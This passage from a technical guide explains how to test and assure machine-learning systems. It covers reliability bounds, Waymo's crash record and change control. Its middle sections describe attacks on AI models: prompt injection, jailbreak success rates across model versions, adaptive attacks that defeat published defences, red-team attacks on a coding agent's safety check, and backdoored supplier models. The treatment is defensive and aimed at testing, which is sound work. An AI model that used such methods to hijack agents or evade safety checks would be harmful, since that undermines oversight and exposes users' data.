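The assessor gains little by claiming that the car is 100 times safer than a human instead of ten times safer, and evidence for the weaker claim is much easier to find. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is ten times safer, the formula gives 76 million miles, only 7 million more than for 100 times safer. Even with a goal of twice as safe, it gives 137 million.

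### A death during the test

A death during the test changes the worst-case prior. The assessor's 90 percent moves from ε to the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, because a death is least likely if the car is almost perfect. The death is then strong evidence for the other possibility, that the car is worse than a human driver. The claim that needed 69 million miles with no deaths now needs about 1.6 billion miles under the formula, compared with about 435 million under the exact binomial method, which uses no prior.

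Under some priors, such as one where the assessor sets the floor at zero and so allows for a perfect car, no number of later successes can outweigh a single failure. In the worst case, the full 90 percent prior confidence is assigned to a car that never kills anyone. One death rules that car out, and the confidence stays at zero however many miles follow. An assessor should therefore choose and justify the floor before testing. Evidence about how the probability is spread below the goal would also help, because the result arises from how little the prior specifies about cars that meet the goal.

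### What breaks the calculation

All these methods assume independent tests. Suppose the 10,000 clean encounters are images from 100 video clips, and the detector nearly always gets either every image in a clip right or every image wrong. Then the team has about 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3 percent rather than 0.03 percent.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons for failures to cluster. A car can enter conditions that cause one mistake after another, and a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state. Salako and Zhao extended the conservative method to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. In some scenarios, a clean record gave less confidence than a record with some failures. This is because a system whose failures come in rare, long bursts can also run cleanly for a long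 time, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence against such bursts. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can end up with even less after a long run of successes.

The tests also have to resemble real use. If the team tested only in overcast weather and 5 percent of real encounters happen in low sun, the detector could pass all 10,000 tests and still miss everyone in low sun, an overall miss rate of 5 percent. The bounds also do not cover attackers, who can choose conditions unlike those tested.

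Mistakes in judging outcomes also matter. If reviewers notice only half of the misses, 10,000 encounters with no recorded misses give an upper bound of 0.06 percent on the miss rate. If the reviewers rely on another model with the same blind spot as the detector, they may never record a miss. Wrongly recorded failures make strict claims impossible to demonstrate, because a judge that fails one correct answer in 1,000 will report about one failure per 1,000 tests even for a perfect system.

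The calculation applies to one fixed system, but developers keep updating theirs. Strictly, each update restarts the count, unless the team can show that the change could not affect the result. Engineers can instead fit a reliability growth model, which projects the trend in failures as developers fix faults. Zhao and colleagues tried this on 51 months of data from the robotaxi company Waymo, which included 528 disengagements, in which a human driver took over. The best models predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. Such forecasts help a company plan its tests, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using them to judge safety, because the latest update could have made the car much worse and the model would not reflect this until the next failure.

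### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, which is enough for these methods to give useful answers. The table compares the cars' crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals come from the exact method for event counts and assume the human crash rate is known.

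| Crashes involving | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

These reductions are much too large to be due to chance. Whether they are fair depends on the human column.

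Waymo must report its crashes to the federal government, including many that a human driver would never report to the police. For human drivers, it uses police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It counts each vehicle in a crash separately, because the mileage total includes every vehicle's miles and an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. For the any-injury comparison, it also raises the human figure to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that federal researchers estimate go unreported. Without this adjustment, the expected figure would be about 700 and the reduction 74 percent.

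The insurance industry's safety institute, IIHS, made its own comparison by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) narrowed 1,692 federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 to 736 distinct crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 percent, and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

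Smaller groups gave less certain results. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 percent above that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 62 percent below the human rate to almost four times that rate. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but its cars had also driven few miles there. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also notes that other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

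The estimated human crash rate depends heavily on the method. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27 for the whole urban area, without weighting by neighbourhood or allowing for unreported crashes. Waymo's own rate there is 0.67, which is 47 percent below the lower estimate, even though its count includes injuries that police never recorded. The claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in these cities is therefore well supported, but the size of the reduction depends on which human estimate is used.

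Waymo's claim that "at least 841 people" avoided injury goes beyond its data. The 841 is an estimate of crashes avoided (1,024 minus 183), and it would be a little over 500 without the allowance for unreported crashes. The estimate also assumes that people would otherwise have driven every mile the cars drove, including the miles they drove empty.

### What critics dispute

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects objections from several researchers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* responds that Waymo's cars endanger people 80 to 90 percent less often by a wide range of measures.

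Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University points out that Waymo's cars drive around half their California miles without passengers, so fewer people are in the car to get hurt. Teoh and colleagues confirm that 31 of the 64 cars in their sample were empty. But airbags deploy even in empty cars, and crashes with airbag deployments are down just as much as injury crashes. An empty car can also injure a pedestrian.

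Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objects that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Teoh and colleagues' data partly support him. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Slower roads probably account for some of the reduction in serious injuries, but they are less likely to explain the fall in crashes at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares types of crash without using mileage, supports the same conclusion.

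Liu also told Zipper in January 2026 that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study has since addressed much of that concern, though it still uses Waymo's own mileage figures.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants companies to disclose how much help their cars get from remote staff. Waymo replies that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. The crash record covers the cars and the staff together, so it would be weaker evidence of safety if Waymo cut the number of staff per car.

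### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies. By January 2026, Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes over about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. With two deaths, the distance needed to show that the cars match the human rate rises to about 580 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

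Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, calculates that the two crashes give Waymo a higher death rate than American drivers, who average about 80 million miles per death. But this compares Waymo's involvement in fatal crashes with a national count of deaths. When two human-driven cars collide and one person dies, the national figure counts one death, although both cars were in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues' data include 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Waymo's rate by the same measure was slightly lower, at one per 64 million. Two events are weak evidence, though, and the exact confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from one per 18 million miles to one per 524 million.

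The newer data cover 271.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance, at a rate of one per 45 million miles. Waymo's count of crashes causing serious injury or death is three, so at most three were fatal if that count is complete. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 percent of the time. The record is therefore some evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but it falls short of 95 percent confidence. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about two billion miles.

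Later crashes will also count, regardless of who was at fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August, which happened after the published data end and outside the five areas they cover. Police records of human drivers' crashes include those caused by someone else's mistake, so a fair comparison has to count Waymo's crashes the same way.

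### New software and new roads

The 271.3 million miles combine many versions of Waymo's software. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo expects human drivers to have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. Under the zero-failure rule, a new version would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it does better. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so this would take weeks. To show the same for fatal crashes alone, the new version would need about 136 million miles without one, and Waymo would probably have updated it again before then.

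The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven fewer miles. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department ordered the company to stop driving on the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order came after the cars encountered construction zones on Highway 101. The department could not have used a low injury rate on city streets to measure how the cars would behave on freeways.

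## Testing against a deliberate attacker

An attacker who finds an input that makes a system fail can use it again and again, so the error rate from ordinary tests no longer applies. Take the checkpoint scanner that detects 95 percent of weapons and misses 18 a year. Suppose half of the people who carry weapons learn a way of hiding them that the scanner misses nine times in ten. The number of weapons it misses in a year becomes

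365 × (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 90%) ≈ 173

A new trial of the unchanged scanner with ordinary volunteers would still give a detection rate of 95 percent. To find the weakness, testers have to search for it as a smuggler would.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and is able to do. Testers need one to decide which attacks to try and how hard to try them. For the hospital's appointment agent, it might look like this:

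| | Appointment agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | See another patient's record or cancel their appointments |
| Knowledge | Which model the hospital uses and how its defences work, but no passwords |
| Access | Can send messages as a patient, but cannot reach the database or the training data |
| Budget | 1,000 messages in a month, with an AI model to write them |

A different attacker calls for a different test. A dishonest employee, for example, may already have access to the database and not need to trick the agent.

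The number of attempts matters because attackers can try again. VentureBeat reports figures from the safety document for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt to hijack it succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, 20 attempts would have produced at least one success 98 percent of the time, so some targets must have been much harder than others. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A success rate should therefore be reported with the number of attempts and the setting.

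An attack is usually called white-box when the attacker knows everything about the model, and black-box when the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers often assume it to find the worst case. Keeping a model secret is also weak protection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent black-box methods can fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries.

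### The kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* is the taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, the US standards agency. It sorts them by the attacker's objective, which may be to disrupt a service, make it give wrong outputs or extract private information. Generative models, which produce text or images, add a fourth objective: getting the model to do something its owner has forbidden. The main types are:

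| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input to a working model | A smuggler gets a weapon past a checkpoint scanner |
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data or the model | A saboteur makes a power station's intrusion detector ignore a real attack |
| Privacy attack | Extracts information about the training data or the model | An outsider learns that someone was in a study of a rare disease |
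| Misuse | Gets round the limits on what a model will do | A user obtains dangerous drug advice from a hospital chatbot |
| Prompt injection | Puts instructions into text the model reads | A message makes an appointment agent reveal another patient's record |

Users' attempts to misuse a model are often called jailbreaks. In the prompt injections that most concern the hospital, the attacker is instead a third party whose text reaches the model while it works for someone else. Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive instructions and data through the same channel.

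The types of attack need different defences. Differential privacy, for instance, is a training method that mathematically limits what anyone can learn about a single person's record. It protects the patients in a study but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. It does not stop an attacker from copying the model or protect the scanner against the smuggler.

### Poisoned data and models from suppliers

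Ordinary testing can miss poisoning. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. If none of the hospital's 5,000 test encounters contains the trigger, a detector with a backdoor can score as well as a sound one.

Buyers are exposed to backdoors because they usually adapt a supplier's model rather than train one from scratch, and the supplier may have collected the training data from thousands of websites. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both the buyer's further training and additional safety training. Nobody can yet check a model's parameters for a backdoor the way an engineer can check open-source code by reading it.

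Poisoning is harder than evasion because the attacker has to influence training. The documented cases mostly involve systems that kept learning after release. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after less than 24 hours because users had corrupted it. At about the same time, attackers made several large-scale attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. A hospital can remove this route by not letting its systems learn from users automatically.

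The hospital can also record where every dataset and model came from, restrict who may change them, and check each download against a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash confirms that the hospital has the file the supplier published, but that file may already have been compromised when the supplier published it.

### Why testers must know the defence

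Developers often test a defence against a published list of old attacks. This is a weak test because they can design the defence to stop those particular attacks, and a real attacker can design a new one to get past it. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The reported attack success rates for most of them were near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack method they thought most likely to work and let it revise its attacks in response to the results. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and checked successful attacks by hand to confirm that they had not just fooled the scoring software. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

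Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90 percent of the time. These four show the range of approaches:

| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens inputs with a second model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

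On a fixed set of attacks, success rates had been as low as 1 percent against Spotlighting and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. The search method succeeded more often against MELON when it had details of how that defence works than when it did not.

On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans because a success by any one of several hundred people counted, but a popular product also faces many attackers at once.

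Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so these rates don't measure a casual attacker's chance of success. They accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. The models behind the defences also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones resist prompt injection much better. The lesson about testing still holds, because a low success rate for old attacks did not predict the success rate of new ones.

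A developer can test a system against a deliberate attacker by alternating attacks and repairs. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the automatic check that Anthropic's coding agent uses to block dangerous actions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again with attacks it had withheld. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Results on the withheld attacks are better evidence because Anthropic could have fitted its repairs to the attacks it had seen.

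### What 720 failed attacks prove

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack the coding agent succeeded in a commissioned test. But later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger succeeded in 60 to 80 percent of a small number of targeted runs, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

Both results can be correct. By the zero-failure rule, 720 attempts without a success give an upper bound of

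3 / 720 ≈ 0.4 percent

but this bound covers only attacks like those in the test. Rehberger had built his for this particular agent. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the counts as three successes in five runs, three in five and four in five. These samples are far too small for a precise rate, and the exact 95 percent interval for three in five runs from 15 to 95 percent. They are large enough to show that the bound does not apply to his attacks. If the true rate had been 0.4 percent, he would have seen three or more successes in five runs less than once in a million tries.

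The 0.4 percent bound may also be too low for the attacks in the commissioned test. Trajectory Labs, the company that conducted it, ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. If the ten runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, there were only about 72 independent tests, and the bound is about 4 percent. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were new to all the tested models, but nobody had adapted them to those models.

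The test was still useful for comparing products. The same attacks succeeded 5.83 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of OpenAI's coding agent, which the company has since updated. Anthropic told Rehberger that its automatic check was a best-effort feature and not a security guarantee, and the evidence supports that description.

Even a true success rate of 0.4 percent would give little protection against someone who can automate the attack. With 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

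1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98 percent

The software developer Simon Willison drew a similar conclusion from a case in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed. Willison (2026) thinks that training models to resist prompt injection has made such attacks much harder to carry out, but he still advises against using a model wherever a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

### Each version needs its own test

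Security results go out of date when the model changes. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An AI model without safety restrictions tried each request twice, once revising its attack in response to the target's answers and once making a single attempt at persuasion, for a total of 15,652 attempts per target model. Franco counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful.

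| Model, in order of release | Repeated revision | Single persuasion | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

The rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled in the next release. There were too many attempts for chance to explain the increase. A buyer who had relied on the earlier improvement to assume that the next release would be at least as good would have been wrong.

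Franco added Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and used a newer model to write the attacks, so the rise could come from a weaker target, a stronger attacker or both. Only repeating the Fable 5 test with the new attacker would show which. Either explanation leads to the same practice for the buyer, because real attackers also get better tools, and a result can go out of date even if the model never changes.

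The models also failed on different requests. Some attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded on technical subjects such as ransomware, where attacks on both Fable models had success rates near zero. Persuasion worked on Fable 5.1 for 45.6 percent of requests about psychological manipulation. A team that retested only the technical subjects would have found Fable 5.1 more resistant than Opus 4.8 and missed its new weakness. None of these figures applies to the later Claude Fable 5.2.

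Fixed attacks would have been misleading here too. Franco ran 46,956 attempts based on standard disguises against each of the first two models, and they succeeded 0.17 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent against Fable 5. Attacks that were repeatedly revised succeeded 50 times as often against Opus 4.8.

The absolute rates depend on the judges. One of the five confirmed only 20 percent of the answers it reviewed, while the others confirmed 58 to 67 percent. The panel's strictness matters less when comparing the three models, because the same panel judged them all.

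### What a mathematical certificate proves

Even if every attack tried against a model fails, a stronger one may exist. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter a model's answer for a particular input. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, note that a single counterexample within that size would refute such a claim.

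One way to obtain a certificate is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, no small change to the original image can overturn it. The size of the change it can withstand is at least

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If each colour value in the image runs from 0 to 1, then with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

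The radius limits the total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so with a radius of 0.58, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each value by 0.58 / √3,072, or about 1 percent of the brightness range. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius allows an even change of less than half of one of the 256 brightness steps per colour value. A certificate like this does not cover a sticker on a road sign or reflective strips on a pedestrian's clothes, which change many pixels by far more.

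A certificate also guarantees only that the detector's answer stays the same. If the detector has missed a pedestrian, the certificate may prove that it would miss the same pedestrian in every slightly different image.

The amount of computation is a further obstacle. To establish with 95 percent confidence that p is at least 0.99, the model must give the same answer on about 300 noisy copies of each input. For a camera that takes 30 images a second, that means running the model 9,000 times a second.

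Formal verification analyses the network's calculations directly instead of relying on sampling. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, and an exact proof may have to consider every combination. With 50 such units there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion, and large models have millions of units or more. Faster methods calculate a range for each unit's output, but the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove anything useful. Vassilev and colleagues add that verification tools support only some of the operations modern networks use.

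Language models pose another problem, because nobody has a good definition of a small change to a text. Adding the word "not" to a doctor's instruction reverses its meaning.

### What robustness scores show

Because large models lack certificates, most published figures come from attacks. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with a standard combination of four attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the CIFAR-10 list held 98 models by July 2026, the newest from 2024. The list for ImageNet, which has larger and more varied pictures, held 30 models and used a limit of 4 steps.

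The CIFAR-10 model in 33rd place classifies 88.25 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and 60.04 percent under attack. A change of about 3 percent of the brightness range is therefore enough to cause errors on nearly a third of the pictures it would otherwise get right. This is a good result by the standards of the list, and the task is much simpler than finding pedestrians.

The average attack success rate can also hide a group of images that are much easier to attack. Jung and Szyller gave 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, choosing images that a model already came close to misclassifying, and then trained a classifier with a common defence. Ordinary attacks on it succeeded 36.82 percent of the time. For the images whose wrong label the classifier had learned, a small change restored the right label 91.10 percent of the time. The wrong labels were added deliberately,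 so the result does not show how many images in real datasets are equally fragile, but a tester who looked only at the average would not know that such a group could exist.

A common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. It makes models more resistant to attack but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose it raised the ordinary miss rate of a shuttle fleet's pedestrian detector from one in 10,000 encounters to two. With 100 encounters a day, the shuttles would miss about four more pedestrians a year, so the training would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than four successful attacks a year.

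### Whether to spend on ordinary security first

Some security specialists would spend little of the budget on any of this, because real attackers seldom need such methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites. Among 4,600 pages that had left the detector uncertain, the researchers identified 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple image edits and none of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, including people in masks and people holding up pictures of someone else. In a later fraud case worth $2.5 million, prosecutors said the suspect had worn wigs.

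On this view, a hospital should first secure its passwords, software updates, training data and suppliers, because an attacker who can log in to its shuttle's control system doesn't need to study how the shuttle detects pedestrians.

The phishing study is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers examined only pages that had made the detector uncertain, so they may have missed more sophisticated attacks that fooled it completely. Research attacks are also becoming easier to produce. Franco's attacks needed no human expert, and the successful ones usually worked within one or two revisions.

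What to spend on first depends on who can reach the learned component. To attack the shuttle's detector, someone has to be on campus and alter what the cameras see. That person could stop or damage the shuttle more easily in other ways, so most of the shuttle's security budget should go to ordinary security. The appointment agent reads messages from anyone who claims to be a patient, so prompt injection is the simple way to attack it.

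Ordinary access control can still limit the damage. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume prompt injection will sometimes succeed and restrict what the model can reach. Suppose the hospital holds 40,000 patient records. If the agent can open all of them, one successful message could expose them all. If the database instead checks who has logged in and opens only that patient's record, the same message exposes only what its sender could already see.

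## Controlling changes and supervising the system in service

Suppose the hospital's shuttles have been running for three months when one fails to detect a visitor on crutches. The team needs to know which version of the detector was in use, what data it was trained on and whether the last update caused the miss. The team can find this out only if it has kept the right records from the start, because accuracy figures don't show any of it.

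### Records of data, models and training

A dataset's provenance record shows where each image came from, who labelled it and what instructions they followed. Suppose the instructions for one batch didn't mention crutches, and some labellers marked people using them as "no pedestrian". The team can use the record to find that batch and relabel it, instead of having to recheck every image.

The team also gives a version number to every dataset, model, threshold and piece of surrounding software, and keeps the old versions unchanged. The shuttle logs these numbers with each decision, so an investigator can rerun the same model on the same image. If someone poisons the data, the team can go back to a version from before the attack.

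Training should be repeatable too. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2018), in *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance*, recommend recording the model's structure, the training data and the settings of the training software, including the seeds that determine its random choices. The team can then retrain the detector, correcting only the crutch labels, and see whether the miss disappears. It should try several seeds, because a single retraining could fix the miss by luck.

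### Release, roll-back and switching off

Before a release, someone who did not train the new version compares its results with limits the team had already written down. The team can then run the new version in shadow mode, where it receives the camera images on all five shuttles but controls nothing. Staff review the cases where its output differs from the old version's.

In a staged roll-out, the new version first controls only one shuttle, with a member of staff on board to record misses. One shuttle meets about 20 people a day, or 280 in two weeks. If the new version misses one person in 100, the chance of at least one miss in that time is

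1 − 0.99²⁸⁰ ≈ 94 percent

But if the miss rate has only doubled, from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, there will probably be no misses during the two weeks. A staged roll-out catches large defects, so the team has to run larger tests to find smaller ones.

The team must also be able to restore the previous version quickly, along with its threshold and software, and should practise doing so. Restoring the appointment agent's old model does not bring back appointments that the new one cancelled, so the hospital needs a log of every change to the database and a way to reverse each one.

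Incident reports should cover near misses as well as harm. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the full report on the Tempe crash, lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents in which Uber's test cars were driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car never hit a pedestrian. The list contained no warning about people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them. Uber might have had a warning if it had required a report every time the system lost track of a pedestrian or relabelled one.

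Rules for switching the system off should name the trigger and the person who can act on it without asking permission. The hospital might stop all five shuttles after any contact with a pedestrian, and limit them to walking pace after two misses in a week. In a real case from April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alerts (Finlayson and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2021).

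### Which evidence survives an update

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, divide the work into data management, training, verification and deployment. A retrained model has to go through verification again, but the team can keep some of its earlier evidence:

| Evidence | After retraining the detector |
|---|---|
| Hazards, operating conditions and tolerable failure rate | Still valid if the use has not changed |
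| Labelled test images | Reusable if nobody has trained or tuned a model on them |
| Separate tests of the brakes, steering and radar | Still valid if those parts have not changed |
| Miss rates, false alarms and calibration | Measure again |
| Share of the detector's misses that the radar catches | Measure again, because the new version may miss different people |
| Security tests | Repeat with newly adapted attacks |
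| Record in service | Describes the old version, and at most supports a prior for the new one |

Running both versions on the same test encounters lets the team compare them case by case, which is more informative than comparing totals. Suppose the old detector missed 20 people in 10,000 encounters and the new one missed 12. The new version found 17 of the 20 but missed 9 people whom the old one had detected. If the two versions were equally good, a 17-to-9 split or one more favourable to the new version would occur about 8 percent of the time. The team should look at the nine new misses before deciding whether to release the update. If most of the people missed were wheelchair users, the lower total is a poor reason to release it.

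### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices before sale, and makers generally need a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its model every few months would have to apply repeatedly. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new application.

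FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three things: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding on head scans and wants to add new makes of scanner. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the company specifies in advance |
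|---|---|
| Description of changes | Retrain the model up to twice a year to add scanners of a stated type, for the same patients and the same purpose |
| Method | Test on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. For each make, the lower end of the 95 percent interval for bleeds found must be above 90 percent |
| Impact assessment | How adding one make could affect accuracy on the others, and how the company will check |

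If the retrained model finds 380 of 400 bleeds on a new make of scanner, the interval runs from about 92 to 97 percent and the company can release it. If it finds 38 of 40 on another make, the share is also 95 percent, but the interval starts at about 83 percent and the update fails. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from a forum of medical device regulators, says the plan should include a way to record such failures and keep failed changes from reaching users.

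Every change made under the plan has to stay within the device's original intended use, so the company could not use the plan to start detecting tumours. Rewriting the plan generally also needs a new authorisation, though some countries may allow minor edits. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the US guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help makers decide when they must apply again.

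A series of acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. If each update may be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can make the system ten points worse. The maker should also compare each version with the one the regulator authorised, and IMDRF asks for monitoring of cumulative changes. The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance has a similar safeguard for when a competitor seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one already on sale. The competitor must compare its device with the version of the existing device from before any changes under the plan.

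### How the rules stand in late 2026

The August 2025 guidance on AI in medical devices is final but not legally binding. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general as a priority. IMDRF published its principles in August 2026 to bring national approaches closer together, but not every country accepts these plans yet.

The rules are less settled for generative models. FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on these models in August, which is neither draft nor final guidance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that current quality rules require new verification when a maker changes the design, but a generative device's performance may drift without a distinct change. The paper suggests repeating benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of the output and watching for declining performance.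 It also asks whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the FDA has been reluctant to do this in practice, although earlier guidance allows it.

Many generative devices run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model from another company. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* points out that makers may have to monitor that model as well as their own. If the supplier updates it, the device can behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing. A maker can reduce this risk by contracting for a fixed version and running the same test set every day. The FDA's comment period closed in October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 submissions with competing advice.

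### Signs of shifting inputs

Kuwajima and colleagues expect the data a system receives in use to differ more from its test data over time. A team can often notice this change before it knows of any errors, by tracking the share of dark images, the mix of scanner makes, the languages of patients' messages, or how often the model's confidence is low.

The detector's earlier test results show how useful this can be. It missed 0.26 percent of pedestrians overall, but 15 percent of wheelchair users in low sun. Only about a sixth of the test encounters took place in low sun. Suppose that in winter half of them do, and 4 percent of pedestrians use wheelchairs whatever the light. If the miss rate in each group stays the same, the overall rate becomes

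0.48 × 0.1% + 0.48 × 0.25% + 0.02 × 0.6% + 0.02 × 15% ≈ 0.48%

The rate has nearly doubled although the model is unchanged, and the team can predict the increase from a light sensor and a count of visitors. The count should come from a source other than the detector, because the detector's count would leave out the people it missed.

A shift in the inputs is only a warning that errors may have increased. New uniforms for the nurses might change thousands of images without causing a miss. Errors can also rise while the inputs look the same, as when a clinic changes its booking rules but patients keep sending the same messages. To measure the error rate, the team needs correct answers to compare with the system's outputs.

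### Late and missing answers

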